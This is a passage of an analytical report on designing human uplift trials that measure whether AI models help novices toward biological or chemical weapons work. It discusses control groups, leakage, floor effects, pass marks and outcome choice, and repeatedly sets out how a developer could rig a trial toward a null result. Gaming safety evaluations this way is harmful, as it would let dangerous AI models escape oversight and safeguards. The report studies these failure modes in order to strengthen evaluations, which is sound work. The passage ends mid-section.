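One explanation is that they overruled good answers. Zhang found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. In Active Site's laboratory, however, the models often gave wrong sequences and materials, so more trust could have made things worse. The useful skill is knowing when the model is right, which takes some knowledge of the subject. A trial that recruits people who lack both subject knowledge and skill with AI may therefore show less uplift than one whose participants lack only one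 of them.

The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggest testing AI skill at recruitment and admitting only people who have it, balancing the groups by experience, training everyone, or adjusting for skill in the analysis. Amazon's team tried to give each group a similar mix of AI experience, which stops skilled users from ending up mostly in one group by chance. But even perfectly balanced groups can contain nobody who uses AI well, and only selection or training raises the level of skill in the trial.

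People with ordinary AI skills are a poor choice for a trial of worst-case misuse, because a determined attacker can practise for months. Hong and colleagues suggest longer and more frequent training in future trials. A skill test after training would also help, provided everyone takes it before random assignment. If only the AI group took it, dropping the people who failed would make that group stronger while leaving the control group unfiltered.

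### Pay, motivation and dropout

At Active Site, neither the hourly wage nor the completion bonus depended on whether a participant's experiments worked. Zhang's participants on the written tasks were mostly staff paid by the hour, and they also got no reward for good results. Someone planning an attack would presumably care a great deal about succeeding.

Low motivation could lower or raise the measured uplift. People who give up early fail in both groups, which hides the AI's help. But a chatbot also saves effort, so it may help half-hearted people more than determined ones, who would have searched until they found the answer anyway. A bonus for success would bring participants closer to a real attacker's determination, but it would also give the control group a reason to use AI in secret. Zhang cites the absence of such a bonus as a reason to trust that control participants followed the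 rules.

People who leave cause a separate problem. At Active Site, 25 of the 153 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions, 12 from the control group and 13 from the AI group. Two members of the AI group left within 48 hours without ever opening the models. The losses were nearly equal, which is reassuring. If frustrated people had left mainly the control group, those who remained would have been the more capable or stubborn ones, and a comparison of the remaining participants would have understated uplift. (Counting everyone who was assigned, as Active Site did in its main analysis, guards against this but brings its own difficulties.)

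### When people refuse to work without AI

The clearest evidence that refusal can spoil a trial comes from a software development experiment on which no safety requirement depended (METR, 2026). In early 2025, METR had found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). In August 2025, it began a second experiment with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers listed more than 800 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one.

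By then, many developers didn't want to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which it thinks made the problem worse.

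A trial can underestimate how much time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks where it helps most. In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts four of them to two hours each and saves nothing on the other six, so it would save 32 of the 100 hours, or 32%. If the developer holds back two of the four tasks where AI helps, the measured saving falls to 16 of 80 hours, or 20%. If the developer holds back all four, it falls to zero. Random assignment can't correct this, because the developer removes the tasks before they are assigned.

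Tasks also dropped out after METR had randomly assigned them to allow or forbid AI. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if AI was forbidden for it, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the tasks that take longest without AI, the comparison leaves out the longest times and AI looks less useful than it is.

METR estimated that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect. METR believes both estimates probably understate the true speedup, but calls its data very weak evidence of the speedup's size. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis, roughly adjusted for the missing tasks and developers and estimated a speedup of about 20%,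 compared with about 6% across METR's sample. Its author chose assumptions that favour a large speedup and says the figure is not a best guess.

METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks in place of tasks that developers choose. Weapons-related trials normally set the tasks already, so participants can't hold back the ones where AI would help most, but people can still decline to take part. Active Site excluded anyone who refused random assignment, as almost any such trial must. As more people come to rely on AI, those willing to risk eight weeks without it may increasingly be people who never used it much and are likely to benefit least from it. Low pay would probably add to this effect.

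### Novices or trained scientists

People disagree about whether trials should test novices at all. One argument for testing them is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would commit mass murder with a pathogen if they could. A country of 300 million would have 300 such people, but if 200,000 of its residents had doctorates in biology, the expected number among those would be 0.2. Testing novices also suits the question, which Gupta and colleagues take from the safety frameworks, of whether AI creates attackers who didn't exist before.

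Critics of novice trials reply that the number of potential attackers matters less than each one's chance of success. In the same illustration, biologists and novices would pose equal risk if a biologist were 1,500 times as likely to succeed, which could be true if novices almost always fail. Some of the best-known attackers also had scientific training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science, and US investigators concluded that a senior biodefence researcher had posted the anthrax letters of 2001.

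The critics' other argument, probably the better one, is about timing. People with some training know what to ask a model and can spot its mistakes, so they should benefit from a new model before novices do. If safeguards become mandatory only when novices succeed, a developer could release several increasingly capable models that already help trained people past the steps where they get stuck. Zhang's results are some evidence against this, since novices made large gains on written questions that many experts got wrong. But novices need practical skill least on written questions, and the experts did not use the models.

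Experts are hard to test because they are scarce, expensive and unlike one another. A doctoral student and a professor with 20 years in the laboratory may both qualify. Anthropic's chemical trial for Mythos 5 had only three chemists in the control group, so one unusually good or bad chemist could have changed the result. One solution is to have each expert do two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, and to have half of the experts start with AI. Each expert's work with AI can then be compared with their own work without it. However, the two tasks must be equally hard, and an expert who learns a method from the AI in the first task may use it in the second.

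Neither side can recruit the people it is worried about. Paskov and colleagues point out that researchers have to use students, professionals or specialists in place of attackers, and that these stand-ins have different motives and constraints. Cost limits the choice further. One interviewee studying legal work recruited law students because practising lawyers were too expensive.

The wording of the threshold is a better guide to choosing participants than a general preference for novices or experts. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns people with basic technical training, so a trial of undergraduates is directly relevant. CB-2 concerns whether a model can replace rare experts on a well-funded team, and undergraduates who fail at basic laboratory work provide almost no evidence about that. Working scientists would be much closer to those experts, but a developer would have to recruit them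 from the same small pool as its graders.

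## What the control group may use

Uplift is a comparison, so it depends as much on the control group's tools as on the AI under test. Suppose 10% of people succeed at a task with only the internet, 20% succeed with last year's model and 25% succeed with a new one. The new model's uplift is 2.5-fold, or 15 percentage points, if the control group has only the internet, but 1.25-fold, or 5 points, if the control group has last year's model. Under a rule that requires safeguards when AI doubles the success rate, the developer would have to add them after the first trial but not after the second, even though the model is the same.

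The smaller difference is also much harder to detect. A trial needs about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between 10% and 25%, and about 1,100 in each group to have the same chance with 20% and 25%. A sponsor that gives the control group last year's model and recruits 100 people per group will most likely get a null result.

No choice of tools for the control group is neutral. A university researcher told Paskov and colleagues that control participants always have some technology available, so the result is "always relative to something". For example, programmers had autocomplete before they had AI coding assistants. The researcher also noted that people stop calling some tools AI once they are used to them, so "no AI" can mean different things in different years.

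### Six possible comparisons

| What the control group has | What the trial measures |
|---|---|
| Today's internet with AI blocked | What the model adds to what people can do without AI |
| The internet as it stood in a past year | How much more people can do now than they could then |
| Search with built-in AI answers | What the model adds to what people get without looking for a chatbot |
| An earlier model | What the new release changes for people who already use AI |
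| A freely downloadable model | What the new release adds to AI that nobody can withdraw |
| A human expert | Whether the model can replace a specialist's advice |

Researchers often bar the control group from using AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot that compared the internet alone with the internet plus OpenAI's o1 model. An early RAND study of attack planning, which Gupta and colleagues summarise, made the same kind of comparison with models from 2023. The best argument for this design is that it measures everything the AI contributes. The comparison also means roughly the same thing for each new model, which makes trials from different years easier to compare.

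Researchers still have to decide what else to block. At Active Site, Hong and colleagues blocked email and messaging for the control group and let it read discussion forums but not post on them. Participants in the AI group could describe a failed experiment to a chatbot and get an answer, while those in the control group could only read answers to other people's questions. Outside a trial, a novice could post a question or ask a friend, so this restriction probably increased the measured uplift. The restriction is defensible because the team wanted to model someone learning without outside help, and a person planning an attack might avoid asking anyone for fear of discovery. A sponsor that wanted the trial to show less uplift could make an equally good case for letting the control group ask questions.

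Giving the control group the internet of a past year would keep the comparison fixed. A copy from before chatbots would also contain very little AI-written text, which remains on today's web even when chatbots are blocked. But researchers would have to rebuild the old internet with working search and video. The copy would also lack recent papers and tutorials that the model may have learned from, so the measured uplift would include some progress that had nothing to do with the AI.

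Search with built-in AI answers is closer to ordinary internet use, since many people now see such answers without asking for them. But a search company can change the answers at any time, so the control group's tools could change halfway through a trial. Google also makes both its search engine's AI answers and the Gemini models, so in a trial of a new Gemini model, a control group using Google search could be getting help from a closely related model.

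If human experts advise the control group, a null result is no longer reassuring, because a model that helps people about as much as a specialist does may be a dangerous substitute for one. Some of the studies that Paskov and colleagues discuss give control participants this kind of help. The comparison suits a threshold such as Anthropic's CB-2, which concerns whether a model can replace rare specialists. The developer would want the trial to show that the specialists helped more, so it would have a selfish reason to recruit enough participants and measure carefully. It could still influence the result by hiring outstanding specialists and giving the control group unlimited time with them.

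### Whether only added risk should count

The argument for letting the control group use other AI models is that only the risk a release adds to what is already available should count. If anyone can already download an equally helpful model, blocking dangerous requests on a new one protects almost nobody, since an attacker will use the other model, and the blocks will still hinder honest researchers. A comparison with no AI also holds the latest developer responsible for everything that earlier developers made possible.

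Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies this reasoning to Beam, an open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download. The company used what it calls a marginal risk framework to rate Beam's risk as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber attack and loss of control. It defines a Limited model as one that does not materially expand the threats people face "relative to comparable open-weight models".

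Reflection's uplift trial compared ten people using Beam with ten using Kimi K3, another downloadable model, and had no group without AI. The mean score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but the median was zero in both groups, so at least half of each group scored zero and a few people accounted for the difference in means. Even a much larger trial of this design could not show how much either model helped, because it would not measure how people do without AI.

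Reflection's benchmark results show how much the reference point matters. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Beam answered 61% of questions fully correctly, the highest score among 13 models. All 13 scored above 31%, which is enough to beat the median expert biologist, and four others came within about a point of Beam. Beam therefore looks very capable compared with people but unremarkable compared with other models. Benchmarks don't measure uplift, but the choice of comparison could affect a trial's result in the same way. Under a purely relative definition, a whole generation of models could become far more dangerous without any of them getting a higher rating.

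The argument for counting only added risk is strongest when the control group uses models that nobody can withdraw. It is much weaker when the control group uses the developer's own earlier model through the developer's service, because the developer can still add safeguards to that model or stop offering it. If the developer may treat the old model as part of the background, it can use each release to justify the next.

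Even for downloadable models, the argument has a problem when several developers use it. Five developers could each release an equally capable model and justify it by pointing to the other four. No single release would add much risk, but the risk would be lower if all five had held back. Beam's release also lets the next developer use Beam as its comparison.

Large open models can also be hard to access. Beam has about 500 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), far too many for an ordinary home computer, so most people would need a company to run it for them. Researchers who give the control group a large open model that is already running may give participants better tools than many attackers could get.

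Sponsors can also choose which available model the control group uses. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard proposed by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), notes that companies have sometimes compared their models with competitors' outdated scores to look more capable, and warns that similar problems could arise in safety testing. In a safety test, a company that wanted its model to look safer would choose the strongest competitor, because it leaves the least for the new model to add. The choice of Kimi K3, which led several of Reflection's biology tests, is no evidence of bad faith, because it was also a natural choice for a company asking what Beam adds to the best available models.

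Comparing a new model with models already available helps a developer decide whether safeguards on the new model would prevent much harm. Comparing it with no AI shows how much more attackers can do than they could without AI, which a government needs to know when it decides how much to spend on defence. If a developer reports only the comparison with available models, the government lacks that information.

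### When the comparison moves with each release

Suppose 10% of people succeed without AI, and a developer releases five models in a row, each making users 1.25 times as likely to succeed as they were before its release.

| Release | Success rate | Uplift over the previous step | Uplift over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.5% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Second | 15.6% | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| Third | 19.5% | 1.25 | 1.95 |
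| Fourth | 24.4% | 1.25 | 2.44 |
| Fifth | 30.5% | 1.25 | 3.05 |

A rule that applies once AI doubles the success rate would take effect at the fourth release if the control group never had AI. If the control group in each trial used the previous model, the rule would never take effect. After ten releases, about 93% of users would succeed, though no trial would have found more than 1.25-fold uplift.

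One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem, after the story of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating. Gradual changes in the reference point hide a large change in what people can do. Drug trials can drift similarly when researchers compare each new drug only with the last one.

Developers also decide how much each release improves on the last. A single release that tripled the success rate would exceed the limit, but developers could achieve about the same increase with two releases that each multiplied the rate by 1.75 and stayed within the limit. This can happen without anyone planning it, since developers already replace their models within months.

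Multiplying the results of successive trials can recover some of the lost information. Suppose each of the five trials estimates an uplift of 1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.96 to 1.63. Each is a null result because its interval includes 1. Multiplied together, the estimates give an uplift of 3.05, with an interval from about 1.7 to 5.5, which is clear evidence of uplift. The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that each model's effect is the same across the different participants, which would be hard to guarantee over several years.

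A safer design includes a group without AI, a group with the earlier model and a group with the new one. Anthropic did something like this for Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, according to *Section 2*, an outside digest of the model's system card. In a virology trial, average scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 with a version of Mythos Preview set up to work more independently. Participants using Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, against 6.6 for those using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but reporting only the errors would show a reduction of about a third from the earlier model and leave out that scores reached about 2.5 times the control group's.

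A third group costs money, and a sponsor short of participants may drop the group without AI. A sponsor that keeps all three groups still has to choose which comparison determines whether the model passes. If it chooses after seeing the results, it can base the decision on an uplift of 1.25 rather than 2.5 while reporting both numbers honestly.

### Comparisons in recent developer reports

Developers have no common practice for what the control group may use. In the Anthropic trial that Future of Life Institute described in 2025, the control group had only basic internet resources, while the AI group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic's chemical trial for Mythos 5 also had an internet-only control group.

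The control group in the Amazon study also had only internet search. Gupta and colleagues define material uplift as what the model adds to "other publicly available research or tools", and their examples are internet search, open literature and community forums. By July 2026, when they published the study, strong downloadable models were also publicly available tools. Giving one to the control group would have fitted the definition and probably reduced the measured uplift, so Amazon's choice went against its own interest. Another developer could use the same definition and give its control group a downloadable model.

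The definition of uplift that McCaslin and colleagues quote leaves the same gap. It compares access to a model with "status quo tools" and gives internet search as the example. Many people now use a chatbot as part of their status quo, so a developer could defend almost any comparison in the first table as the status quo. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to describe their comparisons, which would at least make the choice visible.

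Anthropic's overall verdicts on new models often rest on comparisons with its other models. In May 2026, it concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable model. In June, it reached a similar conclusion about Sonnet 5, comparing it with its Opus and Mythos models. In July, it judged Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5. These verdicts concern whole models and are not results of uplift trials.

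With this reasoning, small increases in capability can't build up unnoticed across releases as long as the reference model stays the same. If Fable 5 has been thoroughly assessed, and Opus 5 is no more capable and has equally strong safeguards, the assessment covers both. A new human trial for every release would be expensive and might reveal little. But any weakness in the original assessment carries over to every model it is used to cover. The reasoning would also fail if Anthropic accepted a slightly more capable model as close enough and then used it as the next reference.

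### AI use in the control group

When researchers block AI for the control group, some participants may use it anyway, since they need only a phone to reach a chatbot. This is called leakage. An expert told Paskov and colleagues that cheating should be a much bigger problem in these trials than in drug trials, because patients in a control group usually can't get the drug.

Leakage makes the groups more alike and so usually shrinks the measured uplift. In the opening example, control participants can't get the unreleased model, but they can use last year's, which gives a 20% success rate. If 30% of them do so and benefit as much as anyone else, the control group's success rate is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 13%. The measured uplift falls from 2.5 to about 1.92 (25/13), and a rule that applies when the success rate at least doubles no longer takes effect. If everyone in the control group used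 last year's model, the uplift would be 1.25, the same as if the sponsor had chosen that model as the comparison.

Active Site took unusual care to keep the control group from using AI. Hong and colleagues gave participants laptops and phones for the study and enforced the ban on AI with firewalls on the devices and the network. The two groups worked in separate spaces, and software recorded what people did on the study's devices. Participants were allowed to research the tasks only during sessions. At the end, 4 of the 76 control participants reported using AI for the study, in no more than a quarter of their sessions. Excluding those four did not change any of the trial's conclusions.

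That much leakage would barely change the result in the opening example. If 4 of 76 people got the full benefit of last year's model, the uplift would fall only from 2.5 to about 2.4. But the count relies on people admitting to breaking the rules, and firewalls on study equipment can't stop someone from using their own phone at home. Leakage also matters more when few people succeed. Only five control participants completed Active Site's main sequence of tasks, so a single success that depended on secret AI use would have been a fifth of the total.

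A sponsor that wants a null result has little reason to stop the control group from using AI. It can prohibit AI in the group's instructions, let participants work at home on their own computers, and truthfully report the prohibition. Shorter trials are easier to supervise, but they may end before the AI's help makes a difference.

Researchers can also offer an amnesty after the trial, letting participants admit to using AI without losing pay. This should produce more honest answers than a survey whose consequences are unclear. Researchers could also check devices and remove people who broke the rules, but this can bias the result. Removing them shrinks the measured uplift if they were the ones struggling most, because the remaining control group is stronger, and increases it if they were the most determined. The AI group contains similar people, but researchers can't identify them because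 they had no need to cheat. A careful team would therefore report the result both with and without the rule-breakers, and treat the one that includes them as the main result.

The control group can also get AI help secondhand, since a member of the AI group might tell a friend in the control group which method worked. The experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggest scheduling the groups at different times or recruiting people from scattered places, so that fewer participants know one another. They also suggest rewarding people for following the rules, which could partly offset the temptation to cheat when success earns a bonus.

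## Which tasks are set and how success is scored

A trial can show uplift only if some people fail the task without the AI and more succeed with it. If nearly everyone in both groups fails, there are too few successes to compare, which researchers call a floor effect. If nearly everyone in the control group succeeds, the AI has little room to raise the success rate, which is a ceiling effect. The sponsor decides how hard the task is and where to set the pass mark, so it can push a trial toward either extreme without changing the model, the participants or the control group's tools.

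In this invented example, graders score written plans out of 100. The control group averages 50 and the AI group averages 60. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15. The AI gives the same help in every row, and only the pass mark changes.

| Pass mark | Control group | AI group | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 84% | 95% | 11 points | 1.1 |
| 50 | 50% | 75% | 25 points | 1.5 |
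| 65 | 16% | 37% | 21 points | 2.3 |
| 80 | 2.3% | 9.1% | 7 points | 4.0 |

A rule that applies when AI doubles the success rate would take effect only at the two higher pass marks, while one that applies at a gain of 10 percentage points would take effect at every mark except 80. The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the control group's is largest at 80, but with 75 people in each group, about two control participants and seven AI users would pass, and chance could easily hide a gap that small. At a pass mark of 95, fewer than one person in either group would be expected to pass.

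### Too hard and too easy in the same trial

Active Site's laboratory trial had both problems. Its main outcome, the core sequence, required a participant to keep cells alive and growing (cell culture), assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus. Only nine of the 153 participants completed all three tasks, and five of those nine were in the control group.

Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to complete the sequence. From pilot simulations, they assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, or about 14 and 31 people. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting) predicted 12% and 27%. The team's estimate was furthest off for DNA assembly, where they expected 58.5% of the control group to succeed and 18.4% did. A floor effect therefore doesn't show that a sponsor intended it, since this team wanted to detect uplift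 and still got one. But a sponsor that wants a null result can create a floor effect on purpose by requiring several difficult tasks in a row.

Cell culture was much easier. In the control group, 55.3% succeeded, compared with 68.8% in the AI group. Hong and colleagues describe the control group's rate as much higher than anticipated, although their sample-size calculation had assumed 53%. Given that rate, the AI group's success rate could have been at most 1.81 times the control group's, even if all 77 people in the AI group had succeeded. A rule that applies when the success rate doubles therefore could not have taken effect. A rule that applies at a 10-point increase would have taken effect if it used only the observed rates.

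### One trial, several verdicts

The trial's verdict depends on which of its outcomes a sponsor declares to be the one that counts.

| Outcome | Control group | AI group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence (main outcome) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 |
| DNA assembly | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 |
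| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 |

A sponsor that had declared the core sequence or DNA assembly as its outcome could have reported no uplift, while one that had declared cell culture among regular attenders would have had to report a statistically significant gain, the only one in the table. The cell culture comparison is a little less secure because attendance came after random assignment and the AI could have affected it.

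The individual tasks also don't provide independent evidence, because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production. More AI users passed cell culture, so more of them could try. Among those who passed, 14 of 53 AI users (26%) and 9 of 42 control participants (21%) produced the virus. Counting only these participants lowers the ratio of success rates from 1.54 to 1.23, so about half of the apparent gain in virus production came from the earlier task.

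Scoring partial progress makes the AI look more useful. The AI group led at 21 of 22 steps, all except completing DNA assembly. If each step were an independent coin toss, a result at least this favourable to the AI would occur about once in 180,000 tries. But the steps are far from independent, because the same people appear at every step and an early lead in a task carries over to later steps. When Hong and colleagues modelled each task as a whole, they put the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%. That is moderate evidence of a benefit, much weaker than "21 of 22" suggests.

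Final completion is the better measure of what the tested model enables within the trial's limits. Partial progress is more useful for judging what might happen with a better model or a more patient attacker.

Trial designers also have to decide where to place the steps within a task. The team had pre-registered a halfway milestone for each task. At the DNA assembly milestone, which allowed some errors, the AI group was ahead (28.6% against 23.7%), although it was behind on flawless completion. At the virus production milestone, the groups were level, at 13.0% and 13.2%. That milestone required a certain measurement to reach 25%, while the later analysis of steps required only 5%, and the AI group was ahead at the lower threshold. The virus production milestone was also a poor halfway point, because more AI users met the final criterion (14) than met the milestone (10).

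The team's pooled model estimates a ratio of 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) for a "typical" task and an 85.5% probability that the AI helps at all. Its estimate for the core sequence is 1.32, higher than the observed 0.79, because it draws on the other tasks, where the AI group mostly did better. Pooling is a sensible way to handle nine successes, but it assumes that the tasks are similar enough for results on one to be evidence about another. The AI group's trouble with DNA assembly is a reason to doubt that.

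Together, the results fit a modest benefit better than none, but they don't rule out no benefit or a doubling. A binding decision about a developer should still be based on the outcome named in advance, but this safeguard fails if the sponsor picks the outcome on which participants are most likely to score near zero with or without the AI.

### A fourfold gain on a computer

The 4.16-fold gain in accuracy that Zhang reported comes from a study led by the data and testing company Scale AI, published in February 2026, the same month as Active Site's results. The researchers recruited 57 novices for eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten people, most without science or engineering degrees, answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They included graduates in English, film and psychology. Each person alternated between working with AI and without it, which let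 the researchers compare their results under both conditions, but the order was fixed rather than random. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience did the coding tasks, usually one each, and each stayed in one group, either with AI or without it. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half per question to 13 hours for the longest task.

The 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio, since Zhang labels its confidence interval that way. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, or about three and a half times as high, while the odds rose about fourfold. The two measures differ more when success is common. In Active Site's cell culture task, the ratio of success rates is 1.25 but the odds ratio is 1.79. A sponsor could therefore make the same result look smaller or larger by changing the measure, and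 4.16 and 1.42 are not directly comparable because they are different quantities.

Even after that correction, Scale AI's result is much larger than Active Site's. Better models don't explain the difference, because both studies offered OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and Active Site later added newer models. Safeguards don't explain it either, since Active Site had switched off the classifiers.

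The difference in tasks is a better explanation. Zhang's study used written questions, which a model can answer in full, and 80.5% of its AI users asked a model for the answer directly. The questions also contained the technical terms a novice would need in a prompt. Active Site gave its participants only a broad goal and a list of materials, some of them irrelevant. They had to work out what to ask, then carry out the advice by hand.

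This explanation is incomplete, because part of the DNA assembly task was also a design problem on a screen. In that part, the models often gave Active Site's participants wrong sequences. Yet on a coding task about DNA fragments, Zhang's AI users averaged 0.778 out of 1, while the control group averaged 0.167. Zhang's participants on that task could program, which may have helped them use the models' output, and the problem was different.

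Scoring probably widened the gap too. On three of the question sets, participants had to select every correct statement from a list, and one mistake made the whole answer wrong. If a hypothetical question had five statements, people who judged each one correctly 55% of the time would get the full answer right 5% of the time (0.55⁵). If AI raised their accuracy on each statement by about a quarter, to 70%, they would get the full answer right 17% of the time (0.70⁵), more than three times as often. The AI group also did better when Zhang counted how many corrections each answer needed, so the strict scoring affected the size of the uplift but not whether there was any.

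The core sequence at Active Site was just as strict, and its control group succeeded about as rarely as Zhang's did. A hard task can therefore produce a very large ratio if AI can help people complete every part of it, or a null result if there is a part that AI doesn't help with.

### Tasks off the path where AI helps

Overall figures can hide wide differences between tasks. These are some of Zhang's average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

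| Task | Control group | AI group |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | 0.051 | 0.277 |
| Human pathogen questions | 0.104 | 0.413 |
| Coding task on DNA fragments | 0.167 | 0.778 |
| Another coding task | 0 | 0 |
| Long virology design task | 0.582 | 0.534 |

No ratio can be calculated for the coding task, because everyone scored zero. On the long design task, the AI group did slightly worse. Zhang suspects this happened because both groups received the key scientific paper at the start, so nobody had to search for it. Scale Labs, the company's research arm, gives the same explanation. The explanation is plausible but unproven, since only about 15 people did the task and no group did it without the paper.

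A sponsor that wants a null result could put the most useful information in the task instructions. This would remove the part of the work where a chatbot saves the most effort, and it would be easy to defend because a serious attacker might well have found that information already.

Leaving out whole stages can have the same effect. Active Site gave participants an equipped laboratory and didn't ask them to obtain materials or set anything up. Amazon's study covered planning but no physical work. If AI helps people mainly at a stage that a trial omits, the trial will miss that help.

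Researchers also have to choose which of the many routes to the harm to test. In a hypothetical case, there are five routes to the same attack, and 2% of people succeed on each without AI. With AI, 12% succeed on one route and 2% on the others. A trial that picks one route at random has a four in five chance of missing the uplift. If the trial divides people equally among the routes, the average success rate with AI is 4%, twice the rate without it. But an attacker can ask the AI which route is most promising and perhaps get the full sixfold gain.

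The route that matters for safety is the one where AI helps most, but finding it requires pilot studies of several routes. A developer that runs those pilots also learns which routes to avoid in the trial. This is a good reason to have someone else choose the route and to require the developer to disclose its pilots.

Even a task that follows the right route can be unrealistic. One practitioner running a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that a big challenge was making the practice networks realistic enough, because "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift". A practice network with fewer obstacles than a real one may be so easy that the control group succeeds too, while artificial obstacles may stop participants in both groups.

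### Instruments and expert graders

Active Site relied mainly on physical measurement. A machine counted the living cells, an outside company sequenced the DNA, and participants passed if they met a numerical threshold. Neither a grader's opinion nor fluent writing can affect such a score much. However, a participant whose good plan failed because of one clumsy movement can get the same score as one who never came close.

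When the task is to write a plan, trials need expert graders, as Amazon's did. Experts can recognise a promising idea and give partial credit. But nobody carries out the plan, so a high score is only the experts' prediction that it would work, and they may be wrong. A sponsor can also influence the result through the instructions it gives them. For example, if any plan with a serious error must fail, a sponsor that wants a null result can define "serious" so broadly that few plans from either group pass.

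Graders may also be able to tell who used AI. Zhang found that participants' written responses were about 38 words longer with AI, contained more step-by-step lists and were slightly less clear. Amazon's facilitators removed mentions of the chatbot from the plans, but a writing style is much harder to remove. Graders who recognise it might reward the polish, or mark the plan down because they distrust chatbots. A fixed form with short answers would reduce the problem. Asking graders afterwards to guess which plans came from the AI group would help show whether the grading was blind.

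### Changing the pass mark during a trial

Researchers sometimes discover that a criterion can't work as written. Active Site changed three.

- On the second day, so few people were passing the warm-up task, which tested accurate measurement of liquids, that the team added an easier standard for moving on. Anyone who still hadn't met it by day 10 could move on anyway.
- Before anyone submitted a sample for DNA assembly, the team cut the amount of DNA required for the milestone to a fifth, because the kits supplied couldn't produce the original amount.
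- After the last session, but before the analysts knew who had used AI, it cut the threshold for virus production to a fifth.

The change to virus production would be the most worrying if the team had known who was in each group, since all the samples had already been collected. For example, 8 people in each group might meet the original threshold, while 20 AI users and 12 control participants meet a lower one. A sponsor that could see these numbers would know that keeping the original threshold gives a ratio of 1 and lowering it gives about 1.7. An analyst who didn't know the groups would see only 16 passes under the original threshold and 32 under the lower one, and couldn't tell which choice favours the AI.

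Blinding protects against this only if outsiders can check the order of events. Hong and colleagues describe each change and when it happened, and an outside ethics board approved the amendments. Without a dated record, a team could look at the groups, change the threshold and later claim that the change came first.

Blinding also doesn't stop a sponsor under compliance pressure from creating a floor effect, because the sponsor can do so without knowing who is in which group. If it sees that 32 people in total have passed, it can raise the threshold until only two do, which makes a null result almost certain. Active Site's changes all made the tasks easier, which moved the trial away from the floor. A requirement to report results under both the old and the new threshold would expose a change that made the tasks harder. Hong and colleagues report virus production only under the new threshold,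 so readers can't see how much the change affected the result.

Zhang's study had unplanned changes too. The instructions for the last part of the long design task accidentally left out a section, so graders scored people on only seven of the ten criteria. This affected both groups equally, but it made comparisons with models working alone unreliable, because graders had scored the models on all ten. Some participants also found the questions from one set online, so the team stopped collecting answers on that set early and gathered more data on the others. The people collecting the data didn't see results until the end, so they couldn't favour the sets where AI was doing well.

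### The case for narrow tasks

A trial that followed people through an entire attack would be dangerous, even if it might avoid these problems. Active Site used unrelated, harmless materials in its tasks so that completing all of them would not produce anything hazardous. Scale Labs kept its study on computers so that participants would still have to turn any knowledge into physical action. No ethics board should approve a realistic trial of a whole attack, and a sponsor that chooses a narrow task for this reason isn't evading anything.

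Narrow tasks also cost less and are easier to measure. More people can finish them, which reduces the risk of a floor effect, and researchers can see where the AI helps. If Active Site had measured only the core sequence, it would have missed the difference between cell culture, where AI seemed useful, and DNA assembly, where it didn't.

Applying a threshold to each narrow task separately can miss a large combined effect. If an attack has four stages and half of the people succeed at each, about 6% complete all four. An AI that raises the success rate at every stage to 62.5% raises the overall rate to about 15%. The overall rate rises by a factor of 2.4, but the rate at each stage rises by a factor of only 1.25, which would pass a rule triggered by a doubling. This assumes that success at one stage doesn't affect the chance of success at the next. Real stages don't always combine this neatly,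 and Active Site's AI group was ahead on two of the three core tasks but not on the sequence. Still, a developer that tests the stages separately should have to estimate the combined effect.

Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recommend scoring subtasks and using several measures of performance. One also suggests that, before a study begins, researchers ask subject experts and decision-makers how well its tasks represent the real activity and what each possible result would imply, then pre-register those expectations. If everyone had agreed beforehand that failure on the core sequence would be weak evidence about trained teams, a developer could not easily present such a failure later as proof that its model is safe.

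## How long participants are given

A trial's time limit can change its result even if the task and the pass mark stay the same. If the task is hard and the limit is short, nobody in either group finishes. If AI mainly saves time, many AI users finish before most of the control group does, and then the control group catches up. The gap can also grow with time, because people may need weeks to learn to use a model well.

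These invented success rates show two tasks, each with three possible limits.

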